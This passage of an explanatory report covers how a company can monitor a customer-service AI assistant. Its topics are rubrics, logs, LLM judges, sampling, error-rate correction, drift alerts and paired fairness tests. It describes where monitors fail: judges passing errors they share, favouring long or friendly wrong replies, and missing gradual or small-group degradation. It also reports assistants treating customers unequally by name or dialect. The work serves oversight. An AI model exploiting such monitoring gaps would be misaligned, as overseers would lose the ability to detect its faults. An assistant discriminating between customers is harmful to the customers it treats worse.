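This is weak evidence for bias training. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the separate comparisons was. The result also pools decisions made with and without AI, so it doesn't show that the test helped people resist biased advice. Participants' test scores didn't predict their choices. If the effect is real, it may come from being reminded of stereotypes just before the task, and nobody checked whether it lasted until the next day. A telecoms company could try a short reminder at the start of each shift, but it shouldn't rely on an annual course.

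Another idea is to show reviewers how biased the AI is as they decide. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 lay people decide whether to grant prisoners parole. Participants decided alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The gap between how often a participant denied parole to Black and to white prisoners averaged 27 percentage points when deciding alone, 19 with recommendations, and 14 with the chart added.

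The apparent improvement may only reflect the number of decisions participants made, which was 8 alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. With 8 decisions, each racial group has only four prisoners, so changing one decision moves a group's rate by 25 points. People who tossed a coin for every case would show average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points in the three conditions, almost exactly what the study found. The researchers had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers wouldn't matter, but the coin-tossing figures suggest that they do.

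### From choosing applicants to reading replies

All these experiments asked people to choose between applicants or to decide a case. A customer-service reviewer reads a finished reply to one customer. She usually has no second customer to compare, and no grade that shows how the customer's name or dialect affected the draft. This makes her task harder than that of the JRC's participants, who had both and still let the AI's bias through. The draft is also more than a suggestion, because it goes out unless she changes it. But a reply can contain plain mistakes about fees or rules, which a choice between two applicants doesn't. The percentages from hiring and lending therefore don't apply to customer service, though the finding that people don't reliably distinguish discriminatory advice from fair advice, even after a warning, probably does.

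No published experiment seems to have measured how often customer-service reviewers catch discrimination in chat replies. The closest test comes from medicine. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), physicians and specialists in health inequality read answers from Med-PaLM 2, an older medical language model, and marked those they considered biased. The physicians marked 7.8 per cent of the answers to a set of 240 questions, and the specialists marked 22 per cent of the same answers. In a separate comparison, members of the public reported bias more often than either group.

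These questions had no answer key, so the specialists may have either caught more bias or raised more false alarms. A few other answers had known faults. One repeated the myth that Black and white patients have skin of different thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five specialists marked it. Most raters also passed answers that recommended outdated formulas for kidney function, which adjust the result for race. Anyone who knew the facts could see these faults in a single answer. If specialists miss them, a telecoms company shouldn't expect its reviewers to notice that a reply left out a voucher when the omission breaks no rule.

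Readers can judge answers better when they have a comparison. In *Evaluating Nuanced Bias in Large Language Model Free Response Answers*, Healey, Byrum and colleagues (2024) gave a model evidence against one of two preschool teachers and asked which was bad. When the evidence pointed to the woman, the model's answer didn't blame her and gave plausible reasons. When the researchers swapped the two, the answer blamed the man. Trained raters disagreed about answers of this kind, and the first looked reasonable on its own, but the difference was obvious when the two were side by side.

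Healey and colleagues then showed such pairs to untrained online workers, eight for each pair, and asked whether the answers treated both people the same. The workers found every case of bias that three experts later confirmed. But the experts had seen the workers' ratings, so the agreement wasn't independent. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders compared paired answers about care for seriously ill patients and found bias in 26 per cent of them.

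Reviewing answers in pairs doesn't always expose more bias. In the Med-PaLM 2 study, raters usually reported bias less often when they judged two answers together than when they judged each one separately, with a pair counted as biased if either answer was marked. Seeing both answers may show that some suspicious differences are justified. Ordinary disagreement between raters also makes it more likely that at least one of two separately judged answers gets marked.

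Most real customers have no exact counterpart, so the telecoms company can't put a matching conversation beside every draft, but it can give reviewers a rule to check. If every refusal to refund a recent router must come with a voucher, a reviewer can see that the missing voucher in Samira's reply is a mistake without knowing anything about Emma. The JRC's interviewees lacked this kind of guidance. It works only for benefits that the company has thought to write down, so the reviewer would still miss a colder tone or a less helpful explanation.

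## How does monitoring work, and how many conversations must people read?

A rule such as "every refusal to refund a recent router comes with a voucher" helps a reviewer judge one draft and lets the company count how often its assistant breaks the rule in a month. Monitoring extends this counting to every fault the company can describe. Staff define the faults in a written rubric, software logs and screens every conversation, and people read some of them. Analysts add customer complaints to these findings and track the rate of each fault over time.

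### A rubric that two people apply the same way

*Mind the Goal* (2025), a study of a workplace chatbot, gives a rubric with seven codes for failed answers, including codes for irrelevant documents, unwarranted refusals, misunderstood questions and referrals to the wrong department. None covers a clear, relevant answer that is false. A telecoms company would have to add codes for wrong prices, misapplied rules and omitted options, and say how serious each one is.

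The company can test its rubric by having two reviewers read the same conversations separately. Their percentage agreement can be misleading. If each reviewer flagged 2.6 per cent of conversations at random, they would still agree on 95 per cent of them, because both would leave nearly all of them unflagged. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two people who classified chatbots' responses to disagreement gave the same label 77.5 per cent of the time, for a kappa of only 0.58.

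Some qualities are easier to score consistently than others. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), three people scored 200 complaint-handling dialogues on how fairly the assistant treated the customer, how fair the process was and how fair the outcome was. Their scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had three trained people score telephone conversations with telecoms and retail assistants. For one set of telecoms conversations, each person counted how many turns the assistant took to recover from an error, and their averages were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. Such a large gap suggests the rubric doesn't make clear when a recovery starts and ends.

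Reviewers will still disagree about some conversations after the company improves the rubric. A senior colleague can settle these cases, but the company should record how many there were. If both reviewers flag 90 of 4,000 conversations and only one flags another 30, the fault rate is between 2.25 and 3 per cent, depending on how many of those 30 contain a fault.

### What the log has to contain

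An analyst who in May finds a wrong fee in a March conversation needs to know what information the assistant had at the time. The log should therefore contain the conversation, the documents and account data that the software supplied, and any action the assistant took, such as issuing a refund. It should also record the versions of the model, the instructions and the price list. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meituan, a food-delivery company, judges each conversation against the policy in force at the time. Without a record of which price list applied, a reviewer could mark a correct €80 fee as wrong because the price changed a week later.

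The software that looks for faults needs version numbers too. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the retailer Lowe's that scores about 50,000 chatbot records a day. With each score, the system records the date, the version of the scoring model and a code for the model's settings. If scores fall overnight, analysts can check whether Lowe's changed the chatbot or the scoring.

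### Screening every conversation

An automated screen checks all 200,000 of the telecoms company's monthly conversations. Ordinary software can do part of this work, for example by comparing each fee in a reply with the price list or each promised refund with the payment records. For faults that depend on meaning, companies usually have a language model score the conversation against the rubric. Researchers call such a model a judge.

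At Meituan, a model from outside the company first gives each conversation a suspicion score and points to the evidence. For cases selected for closer analysis, it identifies what the customer wanted, what the assistant did or promised, and which rule that broke. A separate review then challenges the finding. The judge isn't shown whether another system has already marked the conversation as faulty or which version of the assistant wrote the reply, so it can't base its decision on either.

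Meituan counts a fault only if the review confirms it, and divides the confirmed faults by all conversations, including those not analysed closely. Jiang and colleagues point out that the result is a lower bound on the true fault rate, provided the confirmed faults are real. Models inspect the conversations, while people approve each new version of the assistant. A company that wants to know how many faults its screen misses also needs people to read conversations.

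### How much a random sample reveals

If a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations contain no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives about 3/n. So if people read 4,000 random conversations without finding a particular fault, the company can be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3 in 4,000. That still allows for up to 150 cases among the month's 200,000 conversations.

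The same formula shows how many conversations people must read to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one example:

| How often the fault occurs | Cases in a month | Conversations to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Cases expected in a sample of 4,000 | Chance that the 4,000 include at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 299 | 40 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 2,995 | 4 | 98% |
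| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 29,956 | 0.4 | 33% |

A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations affects 200 of the company's conversations a month, and a sample of 4,000 will contain about four of them. Finding four shows that the fault exists and that it plausibly occurs between 55 and 510 times a month. But the other 196 customers still have a wrong answer. To find them, an analyst has to work out what the four cases have in common. If all four customers were moving house, she can search the log for every conversation about moving.

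These figures hold only if reviewers notice every fault in the conversations they read. Reviewers who catch only 60 per cent must read about 5,000 conversations, instead of 3,000, to have the same chance of noticing a one-in-1,000 fault. Careful reading can also take much longer than the four minutes per conversation assumed for the telecoms company. Singh and colleagues' evaluators needed about 24 to 36 minutes per case, partly because they compared voice and text versions and traced each error through the conversation.

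The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many conversations people read, not on their share of the total. A sample of 4,000 would be about as informative if the company had two million conversations a month. But the software must choose the sample at random from the whole month, including nights, weekends and conversations that customers abandoned.

A random sample provides little information about uncommon subjects. If 2,000 customers a month ask about moving house, only about 40 of their conversations will be in the sample. Even if none of those 40 contains a fault, the true fault rate for that subject could be as high as 7 per cent. The company can read another 500 conversations on the subject, and if it finds no faults, that upper limit falls to 0.6 per cent. When it calculates the overall fault rate, it must give these extra conversations less weight because it sampled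 this subject at a higher rate than the others.

### Correcting the screen's count

The screen covers every conversation, but it misses some faults and flags some sound conversations. The share it flags is therefore not the share that is faulty:

flag rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

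Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to language-model judges. Suppose the telecoms company's screen flags 6 per cent of conversations, with a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent. The true rate is 0.02 ÷ 0.76, or about 2.6 per cent. In round numbers, the month looks like this:

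| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,210 | 7,790 | 12,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,050 | 186,950 | 188,000 |
| Total | 5,260 | 194,740 | 200,000 |

Almost two-thirds of the flags are false alarms, so the flag rate is more than twice the true fault rate. People who read only the flagged conversations can identify the false alarms, but they won't see the 1,050 faulty conversations that the screen missed. They also can't tell whether the screen is getting worse. If its catch rate fell from 80 to 40 per cent, the flag rate would drop from 6 to about 5 per cent, and the company might think the assistant had improved.

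Reading both groups solves this problem. Suppose people read 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find 350 faults, then read 3,000 of the unflagged ones and find 17. Scaling each result up to its whole group gives an estimated 4,200 faults among the flagged conversations and 1,065 among the rest, or 2.6 per cent of all conversations. The plausible range is 2.3 to 2.9 per cent, compared with 2.1 to 3.1 per cent if people had read 4,000 conversations chosen without using the screen. The screen's estimated catch rate is 80 per cent, but it could be between about 71 and 87 per cent because the estimate relies on only 17 missed faults.

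A company may instead measure the screen's error rates once, on a set of conversations that people have labelled, and apply the formula every month. The accuracy of the result then depends on that set. If the company measures the false-alarm rate on 500 sound conversations and the catch rate on 100 faulty ones, Lee and colleagues' method gives a range from almost zero to nearly 5 per cent. With 5,000 sound conversations, the range narrows to between 1.9 and 3.4 per cent. When faults are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate greatly affects the result because that rate applies to nearly every conversation.

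*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that screening more conversations reduces the uncertainty about the flag rate but not the uncertainty in the human labels. The correction formula can even produce a negative rate, for example when the screen flags 3 per cent of conversations and the company believes the screen's false-alarm rate is 4 per cent. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product and film recommendations. For one catalogue, the researchers had only three human labels of one type, and three of their four corrected rates were negative.

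In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates how much human reading an LLM judge can save. The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in people's ratings that the judge's ratings predict. With an R² of 0.7, 65 human reviews combined with 2,000 automated ones are as precise as 200 human reviews alone. With an R² of zero, the judge saves nothing. The telecoms screen has an R² of only about 0.26 because it raises so many false alarms. By Kim's formula, using it would reduce the number of randomly chosen conversations people must read from 4,000 to about 3,000.

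### How well language models judge conversations

The 80 per cent catch rate is invented, and a company has to measure its own. Published studies mostly report how often a judge agrees with people, and the results are often good. At Alibaba, a model rated customers' feelings in service chats, and people checked 500 of the ratings. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports 87 per cent agreement. In one mistake, the model rated "Hello, why can I not use the red envelopes?" as neutral, apparently because of the polite greeting, but people recognised mild frustration about a promotion that hadn't worked.

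AI judges sometimes agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a study of voice assistants, a judge agreed with people on 82.6 per cent of its verdicts, while the people agreed with each other on 79.3 per cent. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a judge with human annotators on 522 support cases. Measured against an expert's verdicts, the judge outperformed the annotators on almost every measure, and it worked about 15 times faster. But it was checking summaries of conversations, which is easier than deciding whether a customer got the right advice.

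In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each reply, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of them. A judge's yes-or-no verdicts closely matched theirs on those replies, but the judge did worse where the people were divided. The telecoms company can expect its screen to be least reliable on the conversations its own reviewers disagree about.

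The closest evidence on telecoms comes from Singh and colleagues, who work for Sprinklr, which sells customer-service software. They compared people's scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 telecoms and retail conversations. People and models gave similar scores for how efficiently the assistant used its turns. On two measures of safety in the telecoms conversations, such as whether the assistant asked for confirmation before an irreversible action, the scores differed by a factor of three to six. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models were inconsistent about transfers to a human, sometimes scoring them as the safe choice and sometimes as a failure to finish the task. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a company can't assume that a model that reliably flags inefficient conversations will also reliably flag unsafe ones.

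Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. If 2.6 per cent of conversations are faulty, a screen that never flags anything is right 97.4 per cent of the time. In the validation at Lowe's, people labelled 12,980 records, and the judge scored 0.93 out of 1 against their labels. That score measures how well the judge sorted conversations by subject, not how well it recognised unhelpful or untruthful answers. Each record had only one human label, so Kumar M and colleagues couldn't measure how often people disagreed.

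It also matters which people provide the labels. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of three experts and five online workers. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts but only 0.04 with the workers. The workers agreed well among themselves, so they were rating something different from the experts, not rating at random. A telecoms company could see a similar split between its compliance staff and its customers, so it should say whose judgement its screen is meant to reproduce.

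### Biases and shared errors

Judges also have biases unrelated to whether a reply is right. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several from earlier research, including preferences for answers in a certain position, longer answers and a certain tone. Position doesn't matter when a screen scores one conversation at a time, but length and tone do. A long, friendly reply with the wrong fee may score higher than a curt one with the right fee.

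LLM judges also tend to favour their own output, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) finds this even in models that reason before answering. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that the preference can extend to related models. Part of this apparent preference may be ordinary error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge that got a question wrong is also likely to misjudge other models' answers to it. Researchers should therefore compare how the judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats similar wrong answers from other models.

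A telecoms company's screening model passes mistakes it would have made itself, and this matters more to the company than why it happens. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used the most accurate model from each provider or design as a judge. Every judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct when it had given the same wrong answer. Some judges overestimated models from their own provider even more.

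Choosing a judge from another provider should reduce this problem but won't remove it. Using several judges also has limits, because they can share a bias that averaging their ratings won't correct. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of how wordy an answer was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

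The screen also needs its own sources, such as the billing system, so that it doesn't repeat errors in the assistant's price list. People who read unflagged conversations should have the current prices and rules from the departments that set them.

### Finding faults that nobody has listed

A random sample is slow to reveal new kinds of fault, so people also need to read conversations chosen because they look suspicious. A company that reads only the most suspicious ones will just find more of what its screen already detects. Meituan also selects borderline cases, where the screen's result is uncertain, and some cases with low scores or on rare subjects, where the screen may be missing faults. Meituan's system sends these cases to models for closer analysis, but a telecoms company could choose cases for its human reviewers in the same way.

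This kind of reading can't produce an overall fault rate, because the conversations aren't representative. *MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal-health assistant whose reviewers read filtered conversations every week to find recurring problems, such as missed emergencies or failures to use what the user had already said, and recommend changes. The team didn't use these reviews to estimate how often the assistant was right.

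Another approach is to look for patterns across conversations without reading any of them. Anthropic built a system for this called Clio, and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model extracts certain features of each conversation, such as its subject and language, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions.
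3. A model gives each group a title and a summary, again without private details.
4. The system arranges the groups into broader categories, which analysts can explore on a map.

Clio drops any group that comes from too few users or conversations, and a model removes summaries that still contain private information. Analysts see only the groups. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects the team already knew, it assigned 94 per cent to the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

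Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that the Clio system found a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed a pattern of abuse. Clio also found harmful translation requests that Anthropic's existing screens had missed, and harmless conversations that the screens had flagged, such as job seekers asking for advice on their own CVs.

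A telecoms company could use a similar system to notice that hundreds of customers were asking about the same confusing letter, or that many conversations about moving house ended with the customer asking for a person. It would be less useful for rare faults, because the minimum group size that protects customers' privacy also hides problems that affect only a few people.

Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. The question should allow the answer "nothing notable". A screen also needs that option, because its false-alarm rate will be high if it is told to state what the assistant did wrong.

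Anthropic also had privacy researchers at Imperial College London try to identify users from results it planned to publish. In two weeks they identified nobody, though they linked one group of conversations to a well-known open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size in future studies. A telecoms company with far fewer customers would have to choose its own minimum carefully, since a group described as "customers in one village who can't pay" could identify people without naming them.

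### Complaints and customers who never complain

Complaints can reveal serious faults that a sample would probably miss. If a fault affects 200 customers a month and one in ten complains, the company gets 20 complaints, while its random sample contains about four cases. The UK Government's advice to let chatbot users report problems and trigger a human review therefore helps the company as well as the customer. The report button should save the whole conversation with its version numbers, so that an analyst can look for similar ones.

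The number of complaints is a poor measure of how many faults there are. Complaints may fall because the assistant has improved or because the company has moved the complaint button. Customers also complain mainly about mistakes they recognise, so a customer who believes a wrongful refusal and never writes again looks the same in the records as a satisfied one.

Satisfaction ratings have a similar weakness, since a customer can be pleased with a friendly answer that is wrong, or annoyed by a correct refusal. Meituan's screening treats low satisfaction, long conversations and repeated requests to speak to a person as reasons to look more closely, not as proof of a fault. Repeat contacts about the same problem are also a useful reason to look, because some come from customers who never make a formal complaint.

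The random sample is the main protection for silent customers, because it includes them in proportion to their numbers. The company can also survey some of them, for example by asking 500 randomly chosen customers a week later whether the assistant's answer turned out to be right. Those who reply may differ from those who don't, but the survey can reveal consequences that don't appear in the conversation, such as an unexpected bill.

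Analysts can also use complaints to test the screen. If they confirm 50 complaints about faulty replies and the screen had flagged only 30 of those conversations, it caught 60 per cent of the faults that customers noticed and reported. An overall catch rate of 80 per cent would then overstate how well the screen catches some of the faults that bother customers most.

### Drift and alert thresholds

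A system that worked well in spring may work badly in autumn. Specialists call this drift, and Gaube and colleagues give it as a reason for overseers to follow results over days or weeks as well as checking individual outputs. Drift can happen because a provider updates the model or an employee changes an instruction. It can also happen because customers ask different questions. After a price rise, for example, more of them ask about cancellation, which raises the overall fault rate if the assistant has always handled that subject badly.

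The company can separate these causes by running a fixed set of test conversations after every update. Jiang and colleagues compare versions on a test set because live traffic keeps changing. Over five rounds of retraining, the confirmed fault rate of Meituan's own model on simulated conversations fell from 6.42 to 1.97 per cent. The rate for GPT-5.4, the model it was meant to replace, was 4.60 per cent. If a telecoms company's test results stay the same while its live fault rate rises, the likely cause is a change in what customers ask. A fixed set gradually becomes outdated, so the company needs to add new questions and correct the expected answers when its rules change.

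The easiest figures to track may not show drift in the quality of advice. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer-support assistant that experts checked before operators began monitoring it. The experts read 747 interactions and found at least one error in 9.3 per cent of those handled by the new assistant, compared with 25.9 per cent in the control group. Operators then monitored the assistant for about five weeks after its launch, and automation, customer satisfaction and response times all remained steady. Steady satisfaction and response times can't show whether the error rate stayed at 9.3 per cent, so experts would have to read more conversations to find out.

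Even when nothing has changed, the fault rate will vary by chance. Suppose people at the telecoms company read 1,000 random conversations a week, and 2.6 per cent are normally faulty. They will find 26 faults in an average week, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) of about five. If an alert goes off at 37 faults, about two standard deviations above the average, chance alone will cause about one false alert a year. A company that tracks 20 kinds of fault in the same way would get about 24 false alerts a year, and staff may start to ignore alerts. Raising the threshold to 42 faults reduces the number of false alerts to about two a year.

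The higher threshold makes the alert slower. If the fault rate doubled to 5.2 per cent, the chance of an alert in the first week would be about 93 per cent. If it rose to 3.5 per cent, the chance would be only about one in eight each week, even though the assistant would produce some 1,800 more faulty conversations a month. Adding up results over several weeks makes gradual changes like this easier to detect. For the most serious faults, such as a missed sign that a customer may harm herself, one confirmed case should trigger an alert.

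The screen's flag rate shows changes sooner because it covers about 46,000 conversations a week. Chance would rarely move it outside a range of 5.7 to 6.3 per cent, so a jump to 7 per cent means something has changed. The jump doesn't show whether the assistant, the customers or the screen has changed, but people can find out by reading some of the newly flagged conversations. When the company updates the screen, it should run the old and new versions on the same conversations, already labelled by people, and measure the new version's catch rate and false-alarm rate before relying on its figures.

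The overall fault rate can also stay almost the same while service gets much worse for a small group. If the fault rate doubled for 2 per cent of the company's customers, the overall rate would rise only from 2.6 to 2.65 per cent, which would probably not set off any of these alerts. The company can detect such a change only by comparing groups of customers.

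## How can monitoring reveal unequal treatment?

A company can check for unequal treatment in two ways. In a paired test, it sends the assistant the same request twice, changing only a sign of group membership such as the customer's name, and compares the replies. In a group comparison, it checks whether real customers from one group had worse outcomes than customers from another who made similar requests. The telecoms company needs both, because the paired test shows how a name or dialect changes the assistant's replies, while the group comparison shows what customers received.

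### Running a paired test

Suppose the company wants to know whether customers with names like Samira Haddad's get fewer goodwill vouchers after a refused refund than customers with names like Emma Bakker's. The test has five steps:

1. Choose real requests. Analysts draw 1,000 refused refund requests from the log at random and remove details that identify the customers.
2. Change one sign of group membership. Software makes two copies of each request with a name from a different group in each. It changes the name everywhere the assistant would see it, including the account record and the email address.
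3. Repeat each request. Software sends both copies several times to a test version of the assistant that can't issue real vouchers.
4. Score the replies blind. Whoever or whatever scores a reply doesn't know which name the request carried.
5. Count the pairs in which the outcomes differ, and note which group did better in each.

The company should use several names for each group, since any one name may also suggest an age or a social class. It could also start from ready-made questions. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) provides a set called *CAB*, which people have checked, and its method can signal a group through a first name alone. Such a set helps a company compare models before choosing one, but it contains nothing about the company's own vouchers.

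Dialect is harder to change in a test request than a name. Harvey and colleagues advise against having a language model rewrite the requests, because models exaggerate dialects. To test Amazon's shopping assistant, they instead used a tool that applies grammatical rules recorded by linguists. Many of the tool's Chicano English versions were identical to the originals, and the team had to replace some Appalachian versions whose meaning had changed. Identical versions make a gap in treatment look smaller than it is, and a change in meaning can create a gap that dialect didn't cause. People who speak the dialect should therefore read the rewritten requests before the company uses them.

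Blind scoring is easy for vouchers, because software can look for the offer. It matters more for qualities such as warmth, which a language model might score. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models as judges of employees' work in 3,000 real contact-centre transcripts. In one example, a model gave opposite verdicts on two conversations that differed only in the employee's name. On average across the models, changing the employee's name to one typical of another ethnic group reversed about 6 per cent of yes-or-no verdicts. Adding cues such as a few Spanish words raised this to nearly 10 per cent.

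Some of those reversals may be random, but they are a good reason to hide the name from the scorer. Instructions to be fair helped only modestly. In a dialect test, the company can show the scorer the standard version of the request beside both replies, so that the customer's wording doesn't influence the score.

### Counting the pairs that differ

The simplest count uses the first reply to each copy. Suppose the 1,000 pairs turn out like this:

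| | Voucher with a group B name | No voucher with a group B name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher with a group A name | 430 | 70 | 500 |
| No voucher with a group A name | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| Total | 470 | 530 | 1,000 |

In 890 pairs, both names led to the same outcome. Of the other 110, 70 favoured group A and 40 favoured group B. If the names made no difference, these 110 pairs should split about evenly, like 110 tosses of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

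(70 − 40)² ÷ (70 + 40) = 900 ÷ 110 ≈ 8.2

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in about one test in 20, and a value of 8.2 or more in about one in 200. OpenAI uses an exact version of McNemar's test to check whether GPT-5.5 Instant follows its safety rules better or worse than the previous model.

The voucher rate was 50 per cent for group A and 47 per cent for group B, a gap of three percentage points with a plausible range of one to five. For every 1,000 refusals, group B would receive about 30 fewer vouchers than group A, worth €600 in total.

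Outcomes can differ by chance even when the name stays the same, so it would be a mistake to report that "the name changed the outcome in 11 per cent of cases". The repeated replies show how often outcomes differ by chance. Suppose the company compares the first and second replies to group A's copies and finds that 90 of the 1,000 pairs differ, 47 in one direction and 43 in the other. Most of the 110 differences between the two names would then have occurred anyway. The evidence of unequal treatment is that these 110 differences mostly favour one group.

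Mayilvaghanan and colleagues' main measure, the flip rate, counts reversals in both directions, so it shows how sensitive a model's verdicts were to details that shouldn't matter, but not which employees would lose out. It ranged from 5.4 to 13.0 per cent across the 18 models.

The company can use the remaining replies to make its estimate more precise. For each request, it calculates how often each name led to a voucher, then averages the differences over all requests. It must not treat ten replies to each of 100 requests as 1,000 separate pairs. If half of those requests concerned the same router, the company would learn more about that router from the extra replies but nothing about other products. Harvey and colleagues sent each question only once, after finding that Amazon's assistant consistently gave the same answer to the same question, which few companies can assume of their own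 assistant without checking.

A result that chance could explain doesn't prove equal treatment either. If the 1,000 pairs had split 50 to 46, the measured gap would have been 0.4 points, but the true gap could plausibly be as large as 2.3 points in group A's favour. The company should decide before testing how small a gap it needs to rule out, and test enough pairs to do so.

### Paired tests of ChatGPT

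The study of ChatGPT by Eloundou and colleagues, first published in 2024, was an early large test of this kind. It examined "first-person fairness", meaning fairness towards the person using the chatbot rather than someone it is judging, such as a job applicant. The study covered two genders, four races and ethnicities, 66 tasks in nine subject areas, and six language models, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*.

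Eloundou and colleagues calculated the study's figure for harmful gender stereotypes by subtracting reversed stereotypes from ordinary ones. The telecoms company does the same in its voucher count when it subtracts the 40 pairs that favour group B from the 70 that favour group A.

OpenAI acknowledges that the study covered mainly English text and used common American names classed as male or female. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a European telecoms company's assistant treats customers who write in Turkish.

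OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 describes a shorter version of the test, with more than 600 prompts. A user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o rates the differences between the answers, and OpenAI says these ratings agree with people's. OpenAI deliberately chose prompts about ten times as likely as ordinary traffic to produce biased answers, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in normal use.

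Difficult prompts reveal a rare problem with less testing, but the division is only a rough correction. OpenAI selected the prompts because an older model, GPT-4o mini, gave biased answers to them. A newer model may have different weaknesses, which those prompts could miss. The shorter test also compares only male and female names.

The telecoms company still needs its own test, because the provider's doesn't cover goodwill vouchers. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that providers and the organisations that deploy their models should deliberately gather information about fairness, so that they can act once they know how people use a system.

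### Comparing real customers

A paired test finds only reactions to the signs that the testers thought to change. Real customers differ in many ways at once, including how they word their requests, how they react to the first reply, and when they give up. A group comparison includes all these differences because it uses what happened to real customers.

Suppose the assistant approves 60 per cent of refund requests from group A and 55 per cent from group B. To detect this gap reliably, the company needs about 1,530 conversations from each group. "Reliably" here means 80 per cent power, or an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap that really exists, with a 5 per cent chance of reporting one when there is none. The number for each group is approximately

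n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance level. For this example, n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025. Smaller gaps require far more conversations:

| Approval rate in group A | Approval rate in group B | Conversations needed from each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 385 |
| 60% | 55% | 1,530 |
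| 60% | 58% | 9,490 |
| 60% | 59% | 37,800 |

A reviewer who reads 40 conversations from each group has almost no chance of detecting the five-point gap. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference between two samples varies by chance, is about 11 points. More than a third of the time, her sample would show no gap or one in group B's favour. Reading more carefully would not help, but software can count refunds in the payment records without anyone reading the conversations.

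Paired tests usually need fewer cases than group comparisons because both groups make exactly the same requests. With as much random variation as in the voucher example, about 960 pairs would detect a three-point gap with 80 per cent power. A group comparison would need about 4,350 customers in each group for the same gap.

### When groups ask for different things

Approval rates may differ between groups of real customers because the groups make different requests. Suppose the assistant approves 80 per cent of requests made within the return period and 30 per cent of later ones, whichever group the customer belongs to. In group A, 60 per cent of requests are within the period, so the overall approval rate is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30, or 60 per cent. In group B, only half are within the period, so the overall rate is 55 per cent, and the five-point gap comes entirely from when customers made their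 requests.

Equal overall approval rates can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose that 70 per cent of group B's requests are within the period, and the assistant approves 75 per cent of those and 25 per cent of the later ones. Group B's overall approval rate is then 60 per cent, the same as group A's, although its rate is five percentage points lower in both categories.

The company should compare similar requests, matching them on factors such as the product, the fault and the time since purchase. But it has to be careful about factors that the assistant influences. If the assistant demands receipts more often from one group of customers, some of them will give up. Comparing only customers who supplied a receipt would leave out those who gave up, and might show no gap between the groups. The safest factors are those already settled when the customer first wrote. The company should also count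 abandoned conversations as an outcome.

Group comparisons and paired tests can help explain each other's results. If real customers in group B do worse but changing the name in a paired test makes no difference, analysts should look at dialect, translated documents or the requests themselves. If a paired test shows a gap that the group comparison doesn't, real customers may rarely show the sign of group membership that the testers changed, or the comparison may include too few customers to detect the gap.

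### Small groups and many comparisons

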